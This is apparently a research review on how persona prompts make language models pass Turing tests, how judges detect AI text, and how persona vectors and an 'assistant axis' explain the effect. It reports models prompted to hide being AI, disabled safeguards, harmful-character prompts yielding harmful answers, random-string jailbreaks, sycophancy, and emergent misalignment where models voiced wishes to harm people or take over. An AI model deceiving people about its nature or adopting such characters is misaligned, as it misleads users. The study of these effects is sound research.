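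A model's score can change a lot while its instructions stay the same. Judges took Blenderbot for human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine and 49% of the time when it talked to a person. That 18-point difference is as large as the effect of the persona prompt on LLaMa-3.1-405B. The 67% is also higher than the 64% of the time that judges took people for human when they talked to other people.

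The researchers also ran a live three-party test through a mobile app, this time giving the model, GPT-3.5, a character. One prompt described Mia, a 31-year-old award-winning chef with a culinary degree, a brother who farms and a partner who works as a food critic. It told the model to answer as Mia, simply and directly, in fewer than 15 words, and never to reveal that it wasn't human. Judges were right in all ten conversations. The model tried to pass as a person in seven of them, and the person imitated an AI in the other three.

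Seven losses in a row show that a detailed character doesn't guarantee success. But that is too few games to estimate closely how often such a model would win, because a true win rate as high as 40% could produce the same run. The conversations were also short, averaging 2.5 exchanges.

One published conversation suggests what went wrong. A judge asked both witnesses to name a project they had done with AI. The person answered "Object recognition". The model replied in a full sentence that it hadn't personally worked on one but was familiar with how AI could help analyse neural data. Its character affected what it claimed to know, but it still sounded like an assistant. Zhang and colleagues list other giveaways, including the length and timing of its replies, and refusals in which it said it was an AI program.

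One possible explanation for this case comes from Bergen, who said in a statement quoted in The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* that models can appear humanlike but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take". Mia's biography gives a model life details to talk about but little advice on how people type. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt and the guidelines for Llama 3.2 1B both give that advice. This hints that style matters more than biography, but the evidence is weak because the three tests used different models, judges and formats.

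Zhang and colleagues then repeated the live test with LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, disabling its safeguards so that the model would not reveal itself by refusing a question. Over 188 trials with 28 participants, judges were no longer always right, and they did better in longer conversations. Because the model also changed between the two tests, disabling the safeguards may not be why judges made mistakes.

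A persona prompt probably adds less when a task leaves little room for style. GPT-4o did all six tasks with no task-specific training, and its imitation detectability stayed between 0.44 and 0.56. A value below 0.5 means judges called the machine's answers human more often than they did the real human answers. In several of the tasks, the answer was a word or two, too short for the default assistant character to show.

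The study also tested two of the changes that Jones and Bergen had proposed for judges. In the language tasks, 33 AI experts were better than other people at recognising machine answers, but no better at recognising human ones. Practice trials with feedback made judges slightly more accurate, but the gain was not statistically significant. The judges only saw finished answers, so these results don't show how experts or trained judges would do if they could ask their own questions.

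### Imitating one particular person

The 19-year-old in Jones and Bergen's prompt is invented, so he only has to be plausible, since nobody can check whether he really likes video games. Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task in their Personal Imitation Game. The interrogator knows a real person, the target, and has to tell that person from an impersonator in a text chat of up to ten minutes.

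In the first version, thirty people played in groups of three friends or acquaintances, taking turns as interrogator, target and impersonator. The researchers gave them topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and disqualified anyone who tried to get round the game with unrelated personal questions, such as what birthday present the interrogator had given the target the year before. The interrogators relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts, and the researchers built a language model system around these signals to imitate one of the paper's authors. The system combines a written prompt with a search through ten years of the author's messages.

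Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues then acted as interrogators. They chose the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The system's win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57% in the first comparison and from about 40% to 89% in the second. Wellyanto and colleagues call the rates suggestive and say that the study could detect only large effects.

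These comparisons are between the system and people, not between prompts, so they don't measure a persona effect. Other work that Wellyanto and colleagues review comes closer. IMPersona had models imitate individuals from their message histories, and further training on those messages worked better than prompting. In the Individual Turing Test, machines did far better when the judges were strangers to the person being imitated than when they were acquaintances. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's tests were all strangers to the invented character, which made the character easier to play.

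Peng and colleagues measured how closely language models matched specific people, rather than how human they seemed. They built "digital twins" of study participants by giving a language model more than 500 answers from each person, then compared the twins' responses with the participants' own. Across 164 outcomes the average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. The twins did only modestly better than the same kind of model with no information about the individual. A long description of a real person may therefore add little to a model's accuracy about that person, even though a short description of an invented person can make a model seem much more human.

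### The size of the prompt effect

The table lists the comparisons in which judges assessed the same model with and without the extra instructions. "Taken for human" means the pass rate in the two-party test and the win rate in the three-party tests. Even the changes in these rates are not strictly comparable, because Jones and Bergen's baseline already told the model to pass as human, while Rahimov and colleagues describe their baseline as having no prompt engineering. This difference should make the gap for Llama 3.2 1B larger, but that gap is close to the one for LLaMa-3.1-405B and smaller than the one for GPT-4.5.

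All four changes go in the same direction and come from two laboratories. None of the models is newer than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Jones and Bergen later tested GPT-5, but only with the persona prompt.

| Test | Model | Taken for human without the instructions | Taken for human with them | Change in points (rough 95% interval) | What the instructions added | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
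| Jones and Bergen, three-party, five minutes | GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | +37 (28 to 47) | A character and detailed style rules | The same pool of judges for both prompts |
| Jones and Bergen, three-party, five minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% | +18 (7 to 29) | A character and detailed style rules | The same pool of judges for both prompts |
| Rahimov and colleagues, two-party, two minutes | Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 56% | +24 (4 to 45) | An instruction to pose as human, human traits and style rules | Separate groups, no random assignment reported |
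| Rahimov and colleagues, three-party, five minutes | Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 29% | +22 (4 to 41) | An instruction to pose as human, human traits and style rules | Separate groups, no random assignment reported |

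## What human and machine judges go by

The persona prompt in the three-party tests changed the length of the witness's replies, their punctuation and slang, how much the witness seemed to know, and how often it asked a question back. Such a change affects the result only if judges notice it and take it as a sign of a human or a machine. Interrogators' questions and explanations suggest some of what they noticed, and tests with other readers, including language models, suggest some of what they missed.

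### What interrogators asked and why they chose

Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to sort the five-minute games by the interrogator's strategy and by the reason the interrogator typed after the verdict. The researchers supplied the categories, and one game could fall into several. In earlier studies, GPT-4o had agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

| Interrogator's strategy | Share of games |
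|---|---|
| Small talk about daily activities or personal details such as a job | 61% |
| Questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asking directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Checking whether the witness knew about the weather or the game's interface | 13% |
| Testing knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic. Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer treat skill at such things as a sign of being human, because computers are so good at them. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* that language models questioning one another ask about science and logic problems more often than people do, but the impostor in that game imitates another model rather than a person.

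Small talk is easy for a machine with a persona prompt. One playing a shy gamer, for example, can plausibly answer "what did you do today" in three words. Verdicts tended to be least accurate when judges asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen attribute this to the models' training data, which contain a great deal of writing about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face, so those answers are easy to imitate.

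Interrogators most often explained their choice by the witness's linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many reported only a gut feeling. An earlier public test, Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, had a similar ranking. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a review of attempts to clone personalities, gives that experiment's figures as 35% for style and 27% for social and emotional traits, and cautions that judges' stated reasons do not establish what caused their verdicts.

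Verdicts were most accurate when interrogators cited how a witness handled questions ("always asks question back") or something the witness didn't know, though other reasons were more common. One interrogator picked the human because that witness didn't know a fact "that any AI should know". The persona prompt instructs the model to ask questions back, though not in every message, and to have limited knowledge of the world and not pretend otherwise. Jones and Bergen note that a modern model has to feign ignorance to pass.

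These are correlations, and they can mislead in several ways. Some witnesses were much easier to recognise than others, so a reason that interrogators used mainly against ELIZA would look accurate regardless of who relied on it. "Always asks question back", for example, fairly describes ELIZA's therapist script. An interrogator who has already spotted the machine may also ask different questions from one who is still unsure. The same doubt applies to the strange messages and attempts to override instructions that were associated with the best results.

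The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific workers. They asked more logic and maths questions, while the Prolific workers asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the undergraduates did better with every strategy except one, so their choice of questions probably explains only a small part of their advantage.

### The "cheap tricks" objection

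Interrogators paid attention to style, which gives some support to the suspicion that the models passed by using superficial tricks, such as leaving out apostrophes. Jones and Bergen replied that to pass, a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They concluded that models might fail for superficial reasons but cannot pass on such tricks alone.

A simple calculation suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Imagine an interrogator who looks only at how casually each witness types, picks the more casual one and guesses if they are equal. The machine always types casually, and so does a fraction *p* of the human witnesses. The machine wins every game against the formal typists and half of its games against the casual ones, so its win rate is

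(1 − *p*) + *p*/2 = 1 − *p*/2

The machine's win rate is above 50% unless every human witness types casually. A win rate of 73% requires *p* to be 54%, so 46% of the people typed more formally than the machine. The machine in this example resembles a person only in its typing. Including a real human in the test does not prevent such wins, because the human may lack the feature the judge looks for.

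Actual interrogators rely on more than one cue, and Jones and Bergen are right that a trick is not enough by itself. A witness that typed in lower case but ignored the questions would soon lose. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a 73% win rate and LLaMa-3.1-405B had 56%, so the prompt cannot account for the whole result. GPT-4.5 may have been better at conversation, or may only have followed the style rules more consistently.

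The reply therefore refutes the claim that typos and lower case are all it takes, but not the more modest claim that a model which can already hold a sensible conversation needs only a change of manner to beat most people. The gap between the two prompts supports the modest claim, since the same model, with the same facts and goal, lost nearly two games in three under the baseline prompt.

### Attempts to separate style from character

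Jones and Bergen changed character and style together, and Rahimov and colleagues' guidelines for the small Llama model also combined typing habits with emotions and anecdotes. Some other studies vary some of these features, but none of those below fully separates character from style in a live Turing test.

*PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts in the voices of many invented users. In one experiment, the researchers wrote each persona in four formats, keeping its content, the rewriting model, the model's settings and the prompt to be rewritten the same. One format changed the text about as much as the others, but raised the share of rewrites that adopted the persona's style only from 3.1% to 5.5%. A description of a person can thus alter what a model writes without making it write like that person. This fits the case of Mia, the chef with a detailed biography who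 still sounded like an assistant and lost every game.

The experiment covered only single messages to a chatbot, so it gives little evidence of how long a model could keep up a style in conversation. In a separate Turing test, 59% of the system's rewrites passed as human-written, compared with 71% of real messages that people had sent to chatbots.

*Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) studies the effect of removing cues. Fifteen people compared a model's reply in a conversation with the reply the real person had sent. When the model had seen the original conversation, 33% preferred its reply, 47% preferred the real one and 20% accepted both. When the model had seen a paraphrased conversation without slang, abbreviations and filler words, nobody preferred its reply and 93% preferred the real one.

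That is a large drop, even for 15 people, but it is not due to style alone. The paraphrase also removed much of the speaker's character, including personal details, demographic information and references to popular culture.

Character may matter in its own right. Jones and Bergen cite a 2024 study by León-Domínguez and colleagues, whose title reports that prompts designed for high agreeableness make a model more likely to pass as human. Agreeableness is a character trait, but judges see it through warm wording, thanks and compliments, so it may be impossible to fully separate character from wording in a text-only test. The practical question is how much of the effect remains when a model has typing rules but no invented person.

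### People and models reading the same transcripts

An interrogator can follow up on a suspicious answer, but someone reading a finished conversation must rely on the questions another person asked. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used this difference to compare judges in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. They showed 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 public test, half with human witnesses and half with machines, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 109 students.

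The original interrogators were right in 65% of these games, the students in 49%, GPT-4 in 36% and GPT-3.5 in 31%. GPT-4 judged real people to be human only 35% of the time, but it judged the best of the prompted GPT-4 witnesses to be human 71% of the time. The students also judged that witness to be human more often than real people, 78% of the time compared with 58%. Neither language model ever judged ELIZA to be human, and the students recognised it as a machine in 85% of cases.

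Recruitment may explain part of the gap between interrogators and readers, since the interrogators found the game through social media and the readers were students earning course credit. But the readers did about as well as the interrogators on ELIZA and on real people, and much worse on the GPT witnesses, which suggests that being able to ask questions matters most when the machine imitates people well.

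The prompted witness did well against both human and model judges, but the two groups' verdicts on individual conversations were almost unrelated. The students agreed with GPT-4 56% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with the original interrogators 44% of the time, both close to chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed 69% of the time.

The students also changed what they looked for. Each read 50 transcripts without being told the answers. Many reported that they first checked for formal language or correct grammar, but later came to suspect witnesses who used slang inappropriately, were too informal or kept their grammar too consistent. Their accuracy rose slightly as they went along. A manner that seems human to a new judge may therefore seem suspicious to one who has met it several times. Prompts that work by matching judges' expectations would have to change as those expectations do.

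### How a persona prompt affects machine judges

GPT-4 failed as a judge in 2024, but newer models may be better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench*, on which Cameron Jones also worked, tested newer models on the conversations from the five-minute three-party experiments. Each model saw the two transcripts from one game, without labelled examples, and had to say which witness was human. It was instructed to ignore the interrogator's messages.

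Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right for 78% of the 557 pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 76%. The interrogators who had held the conversations were right 55% of the time. GPT-4 scored 48% and GPT-3.5 40%, so the older models still did no better than guessing. These averages don't show the effect of the persona prompt.

| Judge | Witness without the persona prompt | Witness with the persona prompt | Change in points |
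|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% | −37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% | −36 |
| Original human interrogators | 69% | 40% | −29 |

The first column covers GPT-4o and ELIZA as well as the no-persona versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. Its percentages fit a group of 286 games, the number with any witness that lacked the persona prompt. Both language-model judges recognised ELIZA every time. Without those games their scores would be about 95% and 92%, so ELIZA explains very little of the drop.

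The persona prompt lowered the machine judges' accuracy by more points than it lowered people's, but only people did significantly worse than chance against persona-prompted witnesses. They usually chose the wrong answer, with a rough 95% interval for accuracy of 34% to 46%. The models lost most of their ability to find the right answer but stayed slightly above chance, with intervals of about 53% to 65% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 52% to 63% for GPT-5.5.

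A commercial detector called GPTZero did better than any language model, and the persona prompt made little difference to it. Detectors like this use statistical properties of the text, such as how well a language model can predict each word from the words before it. Text from a model tends to be more predictable than text from a person. GPTZero was right for 89% of the pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Comparing two witnesses helped, since its accuracy was 77% when it had to label one witness at a time.

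GPTZero's main weakness was ELIZA, which it recognised in only 59% of games. ELIZA's templates lack the statistical marks of a language model, although most people can tell from its replies that something is wrong. The researchers conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than it detects AI in general. A statistical method is also not enough by itself, since DetectGPT, an older tool that also relies on word probabilities, scored 46%.

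So text that fools people can also fool some machine judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judge by meaning, coherence and manner, as people do, and the persona prompt changes manner. But GPTZero could usually tell the prompted conversations from human ones, so they still contained detectable traces of their origin. This also bears on the cheap-tricks objection, because it shows that the 73% win rate did not come from text that matched human text in every respect.

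Some features of the benchmark may inflate the machine judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the witnesses, and their training data may have included writing by those older models. Jones and Bergen's transcripts have also been public since April 2025. But if the judges had simply memorised the transcripts, they should have recognised the persona-prompted witnesses as easily as the others. The benchmark also contains only one persona, and its interrogators knew they were looking for a machine. Ordinary conversations would contain fewer revealing questions.

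### Differences that people overlook

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that a 50% result can arise in two ways. The machine's text may contain nothing that distinguishes it from human text, in which case no judge could do better, or it may differ in ways the judge fails to use. The researchers measured both the difference and judges' use of it, with answers to short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings.

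Each judge read one story and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a model. Half of the judges had to pick the AI's answer and half the person's. All the answers were correct, so judges could not choose correctly just by spotting a mistake. The researchers recruited 3,824 people for one judgement each and ran the same trials with GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges. The models that wrote the answers were not told to imitate a person, so the experiment tests how they write by default.

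The table reports sensitivity, or d′, which measures how well judges tell the answers apart, regardless of any habit of picking the first or second one. Zero means guessing, and a negative value means systematically choosing the wrong answer. With only four judgements for each pair of answers in each order, the researchers' correction for extreme scores would cap d′ at about 2.6.

| Model that wrote the AI answers | Judge | Finding the AI's answer | Finding the person's answer |
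|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise as machine-written than GPT-4's, while the machine judge improved from poor to very good. Each model judged its own answers, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-5 would do as well with another company's model. But models do not automatically recognise their own writing, since GPT-4 often mistook its answers for a person's.

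To find out how much information in the answers could identify their source, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It separated people's answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones, but they still contained most of the identifying information, which people were failing to use.

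One reason may be that many judges relied on an outdated cue. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges rightly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's and differed more in their dense punctuation and lack of typos, yet many judges still went by length. More frequent chatbot users relied on the newer cues when they had to find the AI's answer. Jones and Bergen had found no consistent benefit from chatbot use, perhaps because their best witnesses followed rules about punctuation and length that removed these cues.

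Zhao and colleagues also compared the features that judges mentioned in their explanations with those that predicted their choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in both the feature and its direction, people who judged GPT-4's answers scored about 0.63. GPT-5 scored only 0.30 as a judge. It mentioned many of the features that predicted its choices, but it described an analytical tone and a high level of detail as signs of AI when it was more likely to judge answers with those features as human.

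People's explanations are informative but incomplete, and they were less dependable with the newer model. When people had to identify GPT-5's answer, the features they mentioned overlapped with the ones they used no more than expected by chance. The 27% of interrogators who cited style in the three-party tests is therefore not a reliable measure of how many were influenced by it, since someone who reports a gut feeling may also be responding to a stylistic detail such as a missing full stop.

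### Judging a single text

Judges in these experiments usually had two texts to compare. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time, without web access or examples of human or AI writing. They tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents and ten of those models on about 36,000, including essays, news articles, fiction and peer reviews. The models had to judge separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas.

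The best models have quickly become better at judging whether AI wrote a text's prose. GPT-4o (2024) was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) 94%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly attributed the prose of one in 9,687 human documents to AI. It identified 97% of entirely AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector.

Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI's in 81% of texts with human ideas and AI prose, compared with 96.5% of texts that came entirely from a model. Many of the mixed texts were human drafts that a model had only polished, in some cases changing about 2% of the words, so whether their prose counts as AI's is partly a matter of definition.

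We can't tell from these figures how the same judges would do against a model with a persona prompt. The study's four categories are based on who supplied the ideas and the prose, not on whether the writer was instructed to sound human. The documents also gave judges more evidence, averaging 751 words, whereas a typical witness in the five-minute Turing tests sent about four messages of a few words each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were already over 90% accurate on conversations without the persona prompt, but that accuracy did not carry over to conversations with it.

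The models' explanations listed hedged statements as signs of AI prose, an explicitly stated moral as a sign of AI ideas and precise technical detail as a sign of human ones. As with GPT-5, the cues in an explanation were not necessarily the ones that decided the verdict. Nearly 10% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations of fully human texts included the argument that the document was older than language models. But when the researchers replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts changed, about as many as when they ran the same prompt twice.

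In one experiment, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and told it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model to name the author of each comment. For accounts that the model said it knew and whose real comments it had identified, it named the imitated user from at least one comment in 74 of 166 cases (45%). For accounts that met neither condition, it did so in none of 149.

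The judge had to name a human author, so the test doesn't show whether it would have recognised the comments as AI-written. No person read the comments. But a username is about as short as a persona prompt can be, and here it worked only when the model had apparently learned the user's way of writing during training.

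## Why a short instruction changes a model's behaviour so much

GPT-4.5 won most of its games with the persona prompt and lost most without it, though its trained parameters were the same both times. The prompt added only text, so an explanation has to show how text can change the way a model behaves while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers have looked for explanations in what models learn from their training text, in their internal activity, and in the calculations that turn a prompt into a reply.

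### Many voices and one assistant

According to the role-play account, a chatbot is a program that writes a character's lines. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed this in 2023, a year after Jacob Andreas and others had published related ideas. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) do not claim the idea is original, but they state it in more detail and collect the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog.

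In pretraining, a model learns to predict how documents continue, and to do this it has to represent the people in them. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former coworker David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Similarly, how a forum thread continues depends on how each participant writes. A model trained on a huge number of such documents can therefore write in many different voices, which Marks and colleagues call personas.

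On this account, later training determines the assistant's character by drawing on helpful people and AI characters in the pretraining text. A prompt can do something similar without further training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen example conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

A persona prompt can change a model's behaviour because the model treats everything before its reply as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two speakers are possible, and that after training the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of the assistant over a shy teenager. A description of a 19-year-old gamer is 1,000 times as likely to come before the teenager's messages as before the assistant's, and a ban on full stops is 100 times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent,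 their combined factor is 100,000, which shifts the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the teenager. A few words can therefore outweigh a strong default if they fit one voice much better than the other.

Chat models also learn to follow instructions, so a persona prompt can change a model's behaviour without the model taking on the persona. An assistant told not to use full stops can comply and still be the assistant, as an employee can follow a dress code. Role-play and instruction-following lead to the same behaviour where the prompt states a rule, but they differ where it doesn't. A model that has taken on the persona of the shy gamer should also have his vocabulary and his gaps in knowledge, even if no instruction mentions them.

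### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A prompt can bring about behaviour it doesn't mention, as in an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but never on examples of such responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, the name was enough to make it answer in German, because it had already learned facts about the character.

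Training can have similar side effects. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this effect, called emergent misalignment, by arguing that a malicious character is more likely to sabotage a customer's code than a competent, honest assistant, so the training shifts the model towards the malicious character. The broad change did not appear when the user in the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but writing it on request is no sign of malice.

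Some evidence comes from models that acted human without being asked to. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues suggest that models base the assistant partly on the humans in their training text, and that the resemblance sometimes goes too far.

Some behaviour fits this account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. Random-looking strings of text can also make a model comply with a harmful request, although reading them would not make any character more likely to comply. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model simulating the assistant badly. That may be right, but it makes their account hard to refute, because they can count human-like behaviour as evidence for it and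 explain odd behaviour as poor simulation. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

Assistant training also affects text outside the assistant's own replies. In one test, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. On heads, the user would ask the model to solve a probability puzzle, and on tails, to write a program to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its pretrained base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The assistant's preferences had influenced text written as the user, so a persona prompt may not remove every trace of the assistant.

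### Directions inside the model

If a model represents characters internally, researchers should be able to find and change those representations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and look for directions in which the points shift when the model's character changes.

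Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a method for finding such directions in 2025 and called them persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human ratings, explains the procedure. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language, which software uses to obtain responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

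*v* = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Researchers can then add a multiple of the vector while the model is writing, which they call steering:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, without retraining. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and a tendency to make things up, and steering along them produced the matching behaviour. System prompts, examples in the conversation and further training all moved models along the same vectors. This last result is the most relevant to persona prompts, because a short instruction and a training run can change some of the same internal quantities.

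Much of this structure seems to exist before assistant training. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read emotional content from the activations of base models, which have had only pretraining, as well as from those of instruction-trained versions. Marks and colleagues caution that the representations researchers can interpret may disproportionately be those carried over from pretraining.

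### The assistant axis

Persona vectors describe single traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the position of the default assistant character among many others. They used three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle or a consultant, they wrote five system prompts and asked 240 questions with each, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A language model judged whether each response expressed the role. They averaged the activations over the responses that did to get a vector for each role, and calculated a vector for the model's normal behaviour in the same way.

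In all three models, the direction along which the role vectors differed most had roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and roles such as bard, ghost or trickster at the other. The roles' positions along it were nearly the same in every model, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was very close to the reviewer and consultant end. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearest end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine directions.

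Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis more directly, as the average activations of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. To test it, they picked 50 roles that models usually take on while still calling themselves an AI. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it answered the same prompt as an economist born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the three models to claim a human life. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

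A model can thus accept a role and keep its identity as an assistant. Mia, the chef in Zhang and colleagues' live test, may be an example, but this is a guess because nobody measured GPT-3.5's activations while it played her.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much of a persona prompt's effect depends on this axis. They used prompts that assign a character who would agree to harmful requests. These produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model got only the question. The researchers then set a floor on the model's position along the axis:

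*h* → *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis and τ is the floor. The formula raises the position to the floor if it is below and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on four ability benchmarks. Much of the effect of those prompts therefore ran through one direction, but a substantial part did not. The 60% figure is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and reported the best.

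The axis comes partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful people. In Gemma, the main directions were also nearly the same in the base and post-trained models.

Users' messages can also move a model. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and gave the model under test no system prompt. Coding and writing tasks kept it close to the assistant persona, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved it away. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position. The effect of emotional conversation may have helped the machines a little against the Prolific workers, who asked more about emotions than the undergraduates did.

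The axis alone doesn't explain why the 19-year-old was so convincing. Moving away from the assistant can produce a ghost or a prophet as well as a teenager. In Qwen and Llama, the role of teenager stood out on a different direction, near amateur and procrastinator and opposite roles such as hive and swarm. The directions that separate the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest relates to content and syntax, and syntax matters a great deal to a judge who looks at punctuation. A direct test would measure an open model's position under each of Jones and Bergen's prompts and check whether it predicts the win rates.

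### How far a trained persona spreads

The role-play account implies that a model's traits are linked, so changing its behaviour on one topic also changes it on others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested how regular this effect is. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on narrow sets of questions with unsafe or sycophantic answers, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared on the training topic and on topics outside it.

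The rates on the two kinds of topic followed approximately a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1):

Φ⁻¹(rate on a new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the transformation, and α and β are the line's intercept and slope. For each pair of topics, one line fitted all five models fairly well, with an R² of at least 0.9 in the 14 main comparisons (1 is a perfect fit). Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. Some models also differed from the rest. For example, when the effects of training on extreme sports spread to medical questions, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

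Settings such as the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line without changing the line. The choice of layers to train did change the slope for unsafe answers. When medical training spread to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 10% would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one.

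This regularity fits the idea that training shifts a character, but the effect of layers complicates it. If the model had become a more reckless adviser, its recklessness with medicine should predict its recklessness with power tools, whichever layers were trained. Training the last layers seems instead to have taught a habit more limited to the subject of the training. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely in both cases. Persona prompts may vary in this way too, with some bringing out a whole character and others only the behaviour they name. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this, since they changed models by training and steering, not by prompting.

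### Weights computed from the prompt

Marco Giunti and Fabrizia Giulia Garavaglia (2026) use the GPT-4.5 result to illustrate a general point about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, they argue that a model does more than apply what it learned in training. When a transformer reads a prompt, it computes new matrices from the text and uses them to transform the text further.

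The main example is attention, the operation through which each token takes in information from others. From every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to and uses the results to mix their values:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparisons into proportions that add up to 1. Training fixes the matrices that produce Q, K and V. But K and V themselves depend on the prompt, and they multiply other numbers just as a network's weights do. Giunti and Garavaglia therefore call their entries dynamic parameters, and count them together with similar quantities elsewhere in the network:

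D(*n*) = N[*h*(*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) + 2*d*ₘ] · *n*

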